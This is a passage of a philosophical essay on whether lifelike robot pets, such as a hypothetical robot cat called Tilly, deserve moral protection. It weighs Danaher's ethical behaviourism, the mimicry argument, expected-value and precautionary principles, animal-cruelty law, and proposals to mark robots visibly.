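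Sparrow conceded that robot pets don't bite, trigger allergies or foul the house, and that one with warm, soft fur might relax people as a real animal does. They could also give lonely people something to talk about with others. In *Please Leave Me Your Robot Cat in the Will*, Low described pages of customer photographs of older people cradling the $99 Joy for All cat, which most reviewers had bought for a relative. Low wondered whether the cats were a real help or a product for adult children without time for their parents, and concluded that giving one to a lonely person is not necessarily unkind but could be if it were the whole solution. Sparrow would accept the cat as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top.

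The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim about unconscious beliefs. Genie Boutchia felt protective of Lila while saying that robots have no feelings, and people cry over characters in novels without secretly believing they exist. If people can feel affection for a robot while knowing what it is, the affection needn't involve a delusion, and a maker who encourages it hasn't deceived anyone. He could reply that such affection is still sentimental. Perhaps it is, but being sentimental about a toy is a much smaller fault than being wrong about the world, and it's hard to see why a company should be blamed for it.

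His argument fits people with dementia better, because some of them believe the cat is alive. But someone who can no longer see the world accurately can hardly have a duty to do so. What matters is how the cat affects her life. If she strokes it contentedly every afternoon, she gains something, and unlike the grandparents in the machine, she can still see her room and her visitors. But she is worse off with the cat if she lies awake because she thinks it is injured and nobody will call a vet.

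### Is the confusion fading or growing?

If familiarity teaches people what robot animals are, fewer onlookers will think a kicked robot is in pain, and fewer people will hit one believing it suffers. These reasons against mistreatment will become stronger if more realistic robots mislead people. There is some evidence for each trend, but none of it comes from studies that followed the same people for years.

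Individual children seem to grow out of some of the confusion. In the study with the Australian Shepherd, older children tended to see AIBO as less real than younger ones did. Kahn and colleagues found a similar pattern with Robovie, a humanoid robot that protested that it was scared of the dark as an experimenter put it in a closet. More than half of the 15-year-olds thought Robovie had a mind, a social life and some moral claims, but less so than the 9- and 12-year-olds. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so all of the children were responding to behaviour it could not have produced alone.

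It is less clear whether living with a robot has the same effect as growing up. Constantinescu and colleagues point out that most children in such studies are meeting a complex robot for the first time, and that robots made for children are built for only a few weeks or months of use. Low mentions research in which people lost interest in robot pets over time, but they did not necessarily come to understand the robots any better. The owner of Spaz first admired the technology and became more attached later.

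Yang and colleagues found that viewers projected more feelings onto robots with a more humanlike design, though the videos also showed different kinds of abuse. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) suggests that this effect may have a limit. In an experiment it reports, participants saw pictures of people and were sometimes told that the pictures showed perfectly humanlike robots. Comfort scores averaged 7.01 for the humans and 5.67 for the supposed robots, although the images were identical. Imperfectly humanlike robots scored 4.30. The paper attributes this to people denying robots consciousness and a soul however human they look. If people do the same with robot cats, knowing that a cat is a robot may prevent confusion about its feelings even when it looks lifelike.

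Both trends could continue at once, in different people. Adults who have owned several robot pets may stop wondering whether the latest one is sad. But there will always be three-year-olds who have never met a robot dog and people with dementia who forget what one is, and other people's familiarity with robots won't make them less confused. An engineer who kicks a robot alone in a laboratory may already have no reason to worry about anybody's confusion, but someone who kicks one in a nursery or a care home will have a reason for as long as the robots there whimper.

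## Would a robot that behaves just like a cat deserve a cat's protection?

Suppose a company builds a robot cat called Tilly, and nobody who watches it can tell it from a living cat. For ten years Tilly sleeps beside the boiler, hides when its owner takes out the cat carrier, and sometimes brings in a mouse. After falling off a wardrobe it limps for two weeks, even at night when only a hidden camera could record it. It still runs from a neighbour who trod on its tail three years ago. One reason to think today's robot pets feel nothing is that they do so little, but that reason doesn't apply to Tilly.

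### Looks, behaviour and inner workings

A robot can resemble a cat in looks, behaviour or inner workings, and it can have one of these without the others. A stuffed cat in a museum looks like a cat but does nothing. A cat under a general anaesthetic also does nothing, but it has a cat's brain, and the vet still has duties to it.

Looks matter least for moral status. The museum cat has none despite looking like a cat, and a living cat would keep its status if it lost its fur and a leg. Danaher similarly thinks a robot could have a human being's moral status without humanlike skin, two legs or facial gestures.

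A robot's inner workings are harder to set aside, because very different machines could behave the same way. One version of Tilly might have an electronic copy of a cat's brain, with a chip in place of every nerve cell. Another might be a "Blockhead", named after the philosopher Ned Block, which looks up its response to every situation in an impossibly long list. Both would limp after the fall, and an owner who watched them for years would have the same reasons to protect either one, unless she could look inside.

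### Danaher's argument, premise by premise

John Danaher's ethical behaviourism holds that a robot should have the moral status of whatever it consistently behaves like. Applied to Tilly, the argument in his paper and on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim that something has moral status must rest on evidence that other people can check.
2. The best evidence of this kind is behaviour, and it outweighs all the rest.
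3. A cat's behaviour is enough to justify treating her as having moral status.
4. Tilly consistently behaves like a cat.
5. So people should give Tilly the same moral status as a cat.

Danaher asks for public evidence because nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly. He illustrates this with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts exactly like a human but has no experiences. If a zombie moved in next door, its neighbours could never tell, and he thinks they should treat it like anybody else because people can't have a duty to act on a difference they can't detect.

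The claim that behaviour outweighs everything else is more controversial. Danaher defends it by arguing that people have only ever learned about feelings such as pain through behaviour. Even a neuroscientist who links a pattern of brain activity with pleasure has to ask people in the scanner what they feel. He does not claim that a cat's pain consists of limping and crying, as some behaviourist philosophers would once have said. Danaher allows that pain may be a private feeling, and that the capacity for it may be what ultimately gives a cat moral status.

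Someone who accepts a cat's behaviour as enough reason to protect it, but refuses to protect Tilly, is inconsistent. She must either give Tilly the same status or stop relying on that behaviour in the cat's case. She could decide that guarding an injured paw is better evidence than crying, but Tilly guards its paw too. Danaher thinks any such revision would lead to another set of observable signs, which a robot could also show.

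The match needn't be exact, since no two cats behave identically, but it has to be consistent. Danaher gives the example of a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see him running and jumping the next day, you have good reason to think he was pretending. Tilly has behaved consistently like a cat for ten years, while a Joy for All cat fails this kind of test within minutes because it purrs but never walks.

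Danaher suggests that robots may soon match animals with small repertoires of behavior, such as chickens and mice, if they haven't already. This seems premature, since a mouse builds a nest, raises young and finds its way back to food, and no robot pet on sale does nearly all of that. But his argument doesn't depend on this estimate, and Tilly would meet even a demanding standard.

If the argument works, it could be wrong to damage Tilly, erase its memories or switch it off without a strong moral reason. Owning Tilly would be no excuse, just as owning a cat doesn't entitle anyone to torture it. The damage wouldn't be excused either if an engineer could fit a new leg in an afternoon. Danaher asks whether cochlear implants, which can restore some hearing, make it acceptable to deafen somebody. He accepts, though, that a robot might not need exactly the same protections as the animal it resembles.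 If Tilly's owner backs up its memories every night, destroying its body might be less serious than killing a cat.

*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* treats ethical behaviourism and the relational view as two forms of "minimalism". Both set aside what a robot is like inside, but they could disagree about a robot that nobody has a relationship with. Danaher sees no reason why a robot that behaves like a human should matter less because nobody has named it or bonded with it, and the same would apply to a robot cat.

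### Built to limp

Tilly limps after a fall because its makers wanted it to. Smids raised this kind of objection about his robot dog, explaining that it screams because its designers wanted to imitate a dog in pain.

Danaher answers an earlier version of the objection, from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller. People already design living things to some extent through selective breeding, and genetic engineering may soon let them do it more precisely. A child whose parents had chosen her genes would matter as much as any other child. Danaher also doesn't think a robot matters less because it exists to serve its owner. Evolution gave humans the ends of survival and reproduction, and that doesn't reduce their moral status.

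This shows that a designed being can have moral status, but Smids points out that this is compatible with the objection, which is only that a maker's intentions sometimes explain behaviour better than feelings do. Breeding doesn't usually provide such an explanation. A breeder who chooses the friendliest kittens affects which cats are born, but he doesn't add a purr to make an unhappy cat seem content.

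Smids also doubts that ethical behaviourism can avoid taking a position on what lies behind the behaviour. He imagines a robot that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when somebody hits it and wags its tail like a dog. It matches no animal, so simply comparing it with animals would give it no moral status. But if a robot dog can feel, the mixed robot presumably can too, as long as it has the same processing abilities. So people should look for a capacity such as sentience and infer it when it best explains the behaviour they see. If they reason this way, they have no good grounds for ignoring other evidence about what causes the behaviour, including the designers' plans.

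This is a serious difficulty for Danaher because he too has to decide which behaviour matters. He says it would be odd to deny a robot human status just because it doesn't sweat or scratch its nose. The obvious reason is that sweating and scratching have little to do with the capacities that give humans their status.

Still, Tilly is a much harder case for the critics than a screaming robot dog. Smids thinks it would not be too difficult to build a robot that behaved as if it were self-aware, because people respond so readily to social cues, though he admits he might be wrong. But fooling people is easier than matching a cat in every situation. A designer who wanted to please buyers would have little reason to make Tilly limp in an empty house. If a robot does many things that no buyer would notice, a wish to impress buyers explains less of its behaviour.

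### Signs made for an audience

A gopher snake shakes its tail in dry brush and sounds like a rattlesnake. The sound deters predators that avoid rattlesnakes, even though the gopher snake isn't venomous.

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) use cases like this to explain why signs of feeling in a robot may be poor evidence that it feels. A mimic has a noticeable trait because the trait resembles something else's and an audience reacts to the resemblance. For example, a rattling tail normally goes with venom in rattlesnakes, but the gopher snake has no venom and rattles its tail because of the effect on predators.

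A toy that says "hello" works the same way. The word usually shows that a person intends to greet somebody, but the toy makes the sound because its makers expected children to hear it as a greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that when mimicry explains a sign, the sign alone normally isn't enough to infer that the mimic has what the sign indicates in the original. If Tilly limps and cries because its makers copied these signs from cats with buyers in mind, the limping and crying don't justify believing that Tilly is in pain.

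A cloud that looks like a dog isn't mimicking one, because nobody's reaction to dogs gave it that shape. Children learn a great deal by imitation, but Schwitzgebel and Pober note that a child's crying is normally a direct signal of unhappiness, and a kitten's presumably is too. So it matters how Tilly came to act like a cat.

Suppose engineers trained Tilly on thousands of hours of cat videos and rewarded it only for matching them. Tilly would cry out when somebody trod on its tail because the cats in the videos did. If they had purred instead, Tilly would purr too. Its cry would therefore be better evidence of what the videos showed than of any pain. Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar point about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose initial training rewards them only for matching human text.

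Knowing more about animal pain doesn't remove the problem, because Tilly's designers could read the research behind Sharkey's criteria and copy the changes in behaviour that count as evidence of pain. Each marker they deliberately copy loses much of its value as evidence in Tilly, although it would still be good evidence in a cat. Schwitzgebel and Pober cite Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, who warn against too readily attributing sentience to AI systems designed to mimic human responses. The same caution applies to a robot that mimics a cat.

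The mimicry argument takes away the usual reason for believing that Tilly feels anything, but it does not show that Tilly feels nothing. Similarly, viceroy butterflies are a standard example of mimicry because they resemble toxic monarchs, but a viceroy might also be toxic to some predators.

Danaher says that a consistent performance isn't fake just because someone suspects there is nothing behind it. He thinks only further behaviour could expose it, as it exposed the friend who faked a sore leg. But people also use other evidence to detect pretence. If you knew that your friend was an actor rehearsing a part, you would doubt the limp before you saw him run. And a zoologist can find out whether a snake is venomous by examining its fangs, without waiting for its behaviour to give it away.

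A better reply is that a robot may need to have a feature in order to mimic it perfectly. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that this can happen. The obvious way for a robot to behave for years as if it has a memory is to have one, and Tilly could hardly avoid the neighbour after three years without storing something about him. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that a mimic could fool a godlike observer only by acquiring the feature it mimics, though most observers are much easier to fool.

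The hardest question about Tilly is whether pain is like memory in this respect. A robot that stores information about the neighbour and uses it to avoid him remembers him, at least in the sense that matters here. But pain also seems to involve feeling. On a liberal view of consciousness, a system may be in pain because damage holds its attention, disrupts its plans and changes what it learns. On a conservative view, all of this could happen without any feeling. We can't tell from Tilly's behaviour which view is right, because both are compatible with the way Tilly limps.

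### Relatives and aliens

A living cat also shares ancestors with the people judging whether she is in pain, and her nervous system is similar to theirs. Smids cites the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who compares a lobster with a robot lobster that functions identically. Sebo is uncertain whether either is sentient, but he is less confident that the robot is, because the living lobster is related to us and its body is more like ours.

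Danaher objects to making biology a requirement for protection. Suppose you learn that your spouse of twenty years, who is as loving as ever, comes from the Andromeda galaxy and has a silicon-based body. Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to decide that your spouse no longer mattered, and few people would disagree.

Schwitzgebel and Pober would also give aliens the benefit of the doubt, but for a different reason. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, cosmologists assume that we do not occupy a special place in the universe. If many species elsewhere pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate, it would be strange luck for humans to be among the few that are also conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober extend this reasoning to simpler creatures. So if explorers found a catlike animal on another planet, they could reasonably assume it was conscious, even though it shared no ancestor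 with any cat on Earth.

Tilly's lack of living ancestors therefore doesn't settle the question. Schwitzgebel and Pober would start by assuming that an alien cat was conscious, but wouldn't assume this of a robot designed to resemble a cat, even if the two behaved identically and neither had a nervous system related to ours. They don't think manufactured things are inferior to evolved ones, and would have the same doubts about an alien that had evolved to imitate cats and live off cat owners. Closer to Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* draws a similar contrast between imaginary aliens and chatbots, whose sophisticated behaviour derives from our own.

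Danaher also considers whether a robot's different material, origin and purpose could together be enough to deny it moral status. He answers that it would be mysterious if differences that are individually irrelevant to moral status became relevant together. This is a good answer to someone who thinks silicon is morally inferior to flesh, but Smids treats the differences as evidence about whether a robot can feel, and weak pieces of evidence often add up. A muddy boot, a missing key and a lie about the time may each be weak evidence that a suspect committed a burglary, but together they make it likely.

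### If cats had been robots all along

In 1962, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined discovering that cats had been robots all along. *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990), a dissertation on his argument, compares it with the claim by followers of Saul Kripke that cats are necessarily animals. The two may not conflict if Putnam meant only that, for all we know, cats could turn out to be robots. That dispute is about meaning and knowledge. The moral test that follows adapts Putnam's example but is not part of his argument.

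The test reverses the question about Tilly, from whether a robot should gain a cat's protection to whether cats should lose it. Suppose a vet operates on a cat tomorrow and finds motors and circuits. Other vets find the same in every cat they examine, and historians establish that there never were any living cats. Cats still behave exactly as they always have. Would it then be acceptable to kick one for fun?

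Most people would probably say no, at least until somebody found out more. This supports Danaher up to a point. The discovery leaves behaviour as almost the only evidence that cats feel, and people would still give it some weight. Part of their reluctance might be habit. A woman who has loved her cat for ten years won't stop when she sees a circuit board, and her love is no more evidence of feeling than Boutchia's affection for her AIBO was. But someone who had never liked cats would presumably hesitate too.

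Suppose the vets then found the builders' plans. If these showed that the builders had copied other small mammals and added the purring and crying so that people would feed the machines, the crying would seem much more like Pleo's. If instead the builders had only set out to make machines that could look after themselves, and purring and crying had developed over thousands of generations without anyone intending them, the case for protecting cats would be much stronger. Yet cats would behave in exactly the same way in both versions, so if behaviour outweighed all other evidence, the plans should hardly matter. Prejudice against machines, which an ethical behaviourist might blame, wouldn't explain the difference, because cats are machines in both versions.

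The test also poses a problem for people who would deny protection to all robots. Putnam's cats have no nerves or living ancestors. Anyone who thinks this is enough to deny them protection has to accept that the vets' discovery would prove that nobody had ever hurt a cat, and few people would be confident enough of that to start mistreating cats.

### Evidence beyond behaviour

Tilly's behaviour is some evidence, but how much depends on what else people can find out, especially from the company's records. If engineers copied the limp from videos, or kept adjusting the cry until test customers felt sorry for the robot, these signs are weak evidence. They would be stronger evidence if the engineers had trained Tilly only to get around, avoid damage and keep its battery charged, and the crying had appeared without anyone intending it. Schwitzgebel and Pober say their argument would no longer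 apply to language models that learned mainly by engaging directly with the world, and the same should hold for robot cats.

Even a sign of pain that nobody planned may have an explanation that doesn't involve feeling. A robot with a damaged leg might limp for much the same reason that a shopping trolley with a bent wheel moves unevenly. So engineers would also have to examine how Tilly's program works. Deleting Pleo's whimper would change nothing else that Pleo does. But suppose a single internal state makes Tilly cry, guard its leg, stop playing and avoid the wardrobe for months. Switching off that state would stop all of this at once, a little as a painkiller might in a cat. This would show that the crying is closely connected with Tilly's other behaviour, but not that the state hurts.

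Other discoveries would count heavily against Tilly, such as finding a Blockhead's list of responses or a separate program for each sign of pain. In a more extreme example, Schwitzgebel and Pober would stop assuming that an alien was conscious if it turned out to be empty inside or made of solid wood.

Danaher could accept some of this evidence, because he counts brain activity as behaviour in a broad sense and allows that a robot might have to match it too. But then an owner couldn't tell just by watching Tilly whether it behaves like a cat, and somebody would have to look inside it. Danaher also argues that outward behaviour should take priority, because researchers relied on it to learn what brain activity means. That doesn't follow, since doctors learned to read X-rays partly from patients who were plainly injured, yet an X-ray can now reveal a fracture in somebody who walks normally.

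Similarity to a cat's brain would be stronger evidence than anything in the company's records, because we already have good reason to think cats' brains produce feelings. If Tilly's chips worked together like the nerve cells that process pain in a cat, even a cautious person should take its crying seriously. How close the similarity must be depends on which features of a brain matter for consciousness, and researchers disagree about that. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) has a chapter on ten "possibly essential" features. If engineers found that Tilly had only six of them, nobody could yet say whether the missing four mattered.

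## How should people act when they cannot tell a robot from an animal?

Tilly's owner can ask the company how it built the robot, or pay an engineer to look inside. A man who finds Tilly lying on the bonnet of his car can do neither, and he doesn't know that Tilly is a robot. If he throws a stone to clear the bonnet, then for all he knows he could blind somebody's cat rather than dent a machine.

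Sparrow expected reasonable mistakes of this kind to be rare. But if robots like Tilly became common, people would have a reason to be careful even if no robot could feel anything. A hunter who hears a rustle in a bush shouldn't fire until he finds out what made it, because even if it is probably a deer, it may be a person. The man with the stone is in much the same position. He has an indirect duty not to throw it, owed to the real cat that Tilly might be.

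Suppose he throws the stone and hits a robot. He has hurt nobody, but he took the same risk as a man who threw a stone and blinded a cat, and the outcomes differed only by luck. Learning afterwards that it was a robot doesn't make him less reckless, though he wasn't cruel like Tom.

### The expected harm of a blow

How careful a person should be depends on the expected harm, which is the chance of harm multiplied by how bad it would be. Let p be the chance that the creature is an animal, q the chance that a robot of this kind can feel, and H the harm that a blow would do to a cat.

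With probability p, the creature is an animal and the blow does harm H. With probability 1 − p it is a robot, and there is then a chance q that it feels the blow. If the blow would harm a robot that feels as much as it would harm a cat, the expected harm is:

[p + (1 − p)q] × H

Suppose that H is 1,000 and that the person who strikes the blow gains a benefit of 1, such as a moment's amusement.

| What the person hits | p | q | Expected harm | Benefit |
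|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown cat in the street | 0.5 | 0.01 | 505 | 1 |
| Robot with a label | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 11 | 1 |
| Present-day toy | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |

These numbers are invented and are useful only for showing which doubts matter in which case. In the street, 500 of the 505 units come from the chance that the cat is alive. Someone certain that no robot can feel would set q to zero and still get 500. So the man doesn't need to settle whether machines can be conscious before he puts down the stone.

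That debate matters much more with the labelled robot. About 10 of the 11 units of expected harm come from the chance that the robot feels, and only 1 comes from the chance that the label is on a real cat. A sceptic who sets q to zero gets an expected harm of 1, which equals the benefit to the person striking the blow. The purpose of the blow also matters, since an engineer who would learn something worth 20 could go ahead but a bored teenager could not. For the toy, the expected harm is a thousandth of the benefit, so anyone who objects to hitting it needs a different argument, such as Sparrow's.

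The formula counts a sadist's amusement as a benefit like any other, though many people would say that pleasure in cruelty should count for nothing. It also leaves out the alternatives. The man can usually clap his hands or lift the cat off the car, and if that works just as well, he gains almost nothing by throwing a stone.

The formula gives a more disturbing result if robots greatly outnumber cats. Suppose that only one in 2,000 of the apparent cats in a city is alive, and that the robots feel nothing. The expected harm of a kick is then 0.5, less than the benefit of 1, so the formula permits 2,000 people to kick one apparent cat each for fun. On average they will hurt one living cat, which will suffer as much as a kicked cat does today. Anyone who thinks that 2,000 moments of amusement can't justify this has to give the victim more protection than the formula does. Lookalike robots could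 therefore be bad for real cats even if everyone applied the formula correctly.

### Sebo's principles

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three principles for dealing with beings that may or may not be sentient:

- An incautionary principle permits people to treat such a being as non-sentient.
- A precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient.
- An expected-value principle requires them to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

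He finds the precautionary and expected-value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. He concludes that if either is right, people ought to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status.

The formula for the blow follows the expected-value principle. Under the precautionary principle, the labelled robot's 1 per cent chance of feeling (q in the formula) would count as a certainty, and the harm would rise from about 11 to 1,000. Under the incautionary principle, q would count as zero. Even then, the man shouldn't throw a stone at the unknown cat, because it may be a real cat, and he has no doubt that real cats feel. The incautionary principle applies only to beings whose capacity to feel is in doubt, so it doesn't justify the risk of hurting a real cat.

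History gives one reason for caution. Every generation so far has made serious moral mistakes, as Sebo argues in *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), and people have more often excluded beings that mattered than included beings that didn't. This is a good reason to worry about crabs and fish, but a weaker one to worry about robot cats, because companies design them to win people's sympathy, which makes people more likely to include them by mistake.

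"Precaution" can also mean different things. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary expected-value reasoning, since the expected loss is 10. A distinctively precautionary policy sometimes requires accepting a worse expected result to avoid the worst outcome, such as giving up 10 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, when the expected loss is only 5. If the engineer would learn something worth 20 by hitting the labelled robot, expected-value reasoning allows the blow, but a strict precautionary principle might forbid it.

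Many cases that seem to need a precautionary principle can be handled by weighing expected value. Jonathan Birch opens a book that recommends erring on the side of caution with the story of Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly assumed that she was unconscious and left her intubated without sedation for months. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that expected value explains just as well why this was a mistake, because even a small chance of such suffering would outweigh the drawbacks of sedating her. Clapping at a cat instead of throwing stones at it is a similarly easy precaution.

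### Tiny chances and forty million Furbies

Taken literally, the precautionary principle would make smashing a Furby as serious as killing a cat if there were any chance at all that the Furby felt it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming the harm will happen. They think Sebo would probably agree, since he thinks he can often ignore the risk of harming the microbes in his own body.

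Expected value also gives troubling results when a great many things each have a tiny chance of being sentient. Sebo calls one version of this "Pascal's bugging". Microbes are very unlikely to be sentient, but there are so many of them that their interests might outweigh everyone else's. Toys raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If smashing one Furby has an expected harm of 0.001, smashing all of the roughly 40 million Furbies has an expected harm of 40,000, as much as hurting 40 real cats. By this reasoning, a woman who could save either all the Furbies or 39 cats should save the Furbies, although she would almost certainly be protecting nobody.

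This is hard to accept, but the problem may be the probability we started with. Nobody has evidence that the chance of a Furby feeling anything is one in a million rather than one in a billion. At one in a billion, the expected harm of smashing all 40 million falls to 40, a small fraction of the harm to one cat. So the woman's decision depends on which made-up probability she uses.

A better approach is to require some positive evidence before a risk counts, as Birch does with his idea of a "sentience candidate". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong explain that a being qualifies only if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be good enough to help people identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. Birch includes all adult vertebrates and insects, along with AI systems that have the features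 certain computational theories of consciousness look for. A Furby has no comparable evidence in its favor. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that Birch doesn't make clear how strong the evidence has to be. That could decide whether Tilly qualifies, though it hardly matters for a Furby.

### Care that goes to the wrong place

Wrongly treating a machine as sentient can also do harm. Birch thinks this mistake is often less serious than the opposite one, because people tend to treat a sentient being terribly when they deny that it feels. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that nobody can compare the two mistakes without knowing how often each occurs and how much damage it does, which depends on the science in dispute. *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds* argues that the risks of including too many beings may outweigh those of including too few.

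Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, give an extreme example in which ASIMO, a cute humanoid robot made by Honda, falls overboard together with a human stranger. The robot cries for help so convincingly that a passenger saves it and lets the stranger drown. In a more ordinary example from *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025), a parent is tempted to buy luxury features for a chatbot companion when their children need emergency dental care.

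A robot cat might instead compete with a real one for care. Suppose an animal shelter can pay for only one operation, and must choose between a cat with a broken leg and a damaged robot that has a 1 per cent chance of being able to feel. By expected value, the cat's claim is worth 1,000 and the robot's 10, so the shelter should treat the cat. A strict precautionary principle counts both claims in full, which gives the shelter no reason to prefer either. This is a serious objection to the strict principle, because the cat is certainly suffering and the robot almost certainly isn't.

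Unlike a vet, who can take an X-ray, a driver who passes a still shape on the road at night may have no time to investigate before deciding whether to stop. If half of all such shapes were robots, stopping would still be worthwhile, because an even chance of saving a cat justifies the inconvenience. But if drivers learned that the shape was nearly always a machine, many would no longer check, and some injured cats would get no help.

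### "I thought it was a robot"

Lookalike robots could also make it harder to enforce laws against animal cruelty. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering if the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the act was likely to do so. A man who kicks a cat today can hardly claim that he thought it was a robot, but he could if robots like Tilly were common. A court would then have to decide whether he should have known that the kick was likely to cause suffering. It might reasonably decide that he should have checked first, since he knew that some of the cats were alive.

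Investigators would also find it harder to prove what he had kicked. If a video shows a man beating something that looks like a cat, they may need a body, a vet's record or a witness who knew the animal to prove that it was alive. Inspectors would waste some visits on machines. A neighbour who heard yowling through the wall might not report it if she knew the family next door owned a robot.

Legislators could make it an offence to attack anything that a reasonable person would take for an animal, unless the attacker had good grounds for thinking it was a machine. Like Darling's proposal, this would give some robots legal protection, but it wouldn't depend on evidence that cruelty to robots makes people crueller. Its purpose would be to stop people who hurt cats from excusing themselves by saying they thought the cat was a robot. An engineer could still kick a robot she had built, and the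 man in the locked garage could still beat his own robot dog. But the law would punish some people who had hurt nobody, so it would be better to prevent the confusion.

### Marking the machines

The simplest way to prevent confusion is to make robots recognisable. Toy guns in the United States have an orange tip so that people don't mistake them for real ones. A robot cat could have bright green ears.

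A mark that identifies robot cats protects real ones only if it hardly ever appears on a real cat. In the earlier example, one in a thousand of the cats labelled as robots was alive. If the label were a collar that anybody could buy, a person might put it on a real cat as a joke, or to get away with hurting it. If one in ten of the cats wearing the collar were alive, the expected harm of a blow would rise from about 11 to 109. So the mark should be part of the robot's body and difficult to copy on a living animal. It should also be visible from a distance and in the dark, so that someone about to throw a stone can see it without walking over. Many pet cats already have a microchip, but only somebody with a scanner can read it.

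A missing mark would be less dangerous than a false one. If a manufacturer left the mark off a robot cat, people would treat it like a real cat, which might waste their time but wouldn't hurt an animal.

Some disclosure rules deal with a related kind of confusion. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. This does not help with robot cats, which nobody would mistake for humans. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That could cover a lifelike cat run by AI, but a notice on the box might be enough for the buyer, and a stranger who met the cat in the street would not see it. In Ohio, House Bill 469,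 introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient. This would settle their legal status but not whether they can feel, and it would not help anyone tell a robot cat from a real one.

Marking robots has a drawback if they might matter for their own sake. According to Danaher's ethical behaviourism, Tilly the robot cat deserves much the same protection as a real cat, but bright green ears would show cruel people which cat they could kick without getting into trouble.

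### Feelings that fit the facts

A mark identifying a robot may not change how people feel about it. Flattery gave a similar warning about correcting people's beliefs, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo share this concern. Under their Emotional Alignment Design Policy, which develops an idea from Schwitzgebel and Garza, designers should therefore make machines that prompt emotional reactions appropriate to the machines' real capacities and moral status.

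Designers can make machines that lead people to care too much, as ASIMO did with the passenger, or too little. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a sentient system that longs to live, but its makers have put it in a bland box that can only display the question of whether to delete the program. People can also misread what a being feels. They sometimes find the laboured breathing of flat-faced dogs cute, although it is a sign of harm. They could make the same mistake with a sentient robot cat that purred when it was in pain.

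The policy therefore requires more than Flattery's principle of minimising sentient appearance, because a robot that felt pain would have to show it. But designers shouldn't make a robot feel pain just to match its cries. Schwitzgebel and Sebo consider a video game whose characters feel nothing but seem to suffer when players attack them. Making the suffering real would remove the mismatch, but it would be perverse because it would create thousands of victims.

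A robot cat that feels nothing but can't be told from a real one clearly violates the policy, since people will react to it as if it were real. Today's toys probably don't violate it. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that normal people would sacrifice anything important for a cute stuffed animal or a helper robot because they falsely believed it had a mind, and see nothing wrong with paying to repair a treasured toy. Schwitzgebel and Sebo also allow strong emotions in fiction and role-play, as long as people return to their ordinary attitudes afterwards. But a standard based on normal users doesn't account for people like the woman with dementia who thought her Joy for All cat was injured.

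The policy is hardest to apply to a robot like Tilly, whose moral status nobody knows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that designers can't match emotions to moral status unless they can assess that status with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that designs should encourage an appropriate degree of uncertainty in such cases. A machine that might have moral status could combine a face and a voice with shifting, amorphous features, so that it looked like neither an adorable puppy nor a plain box.

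As a second rule, Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend not creating AIs whose moral status is unclear. By this rule, nobody should build Tilly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that developers may not be able to move directly from machines that plainly feel nothing to machines that plainly deserve moral consideration. That is a difficulty for anyone trying to build a sentient machine, but a company that makes robot pets can avoid it by keeping them simple.

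Schwitzgebel and Sebo think the state should perhaps let companies sell clearly labelled, emotionally misleading AI to adults, but not to children. This is reasonable if the product puts only the buyer's money and affections at risk. A lookalike cat also puts living cats at risk, because people may mistake them for robots, and their owners never agreed to that. Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that stricter rules may be necessary if the risks to third parties become significant. For robots that strangers can't tell from animals, a compulsory mark on the body, such as green ears, seems justified from the start. The robot could still behave like a real cat.
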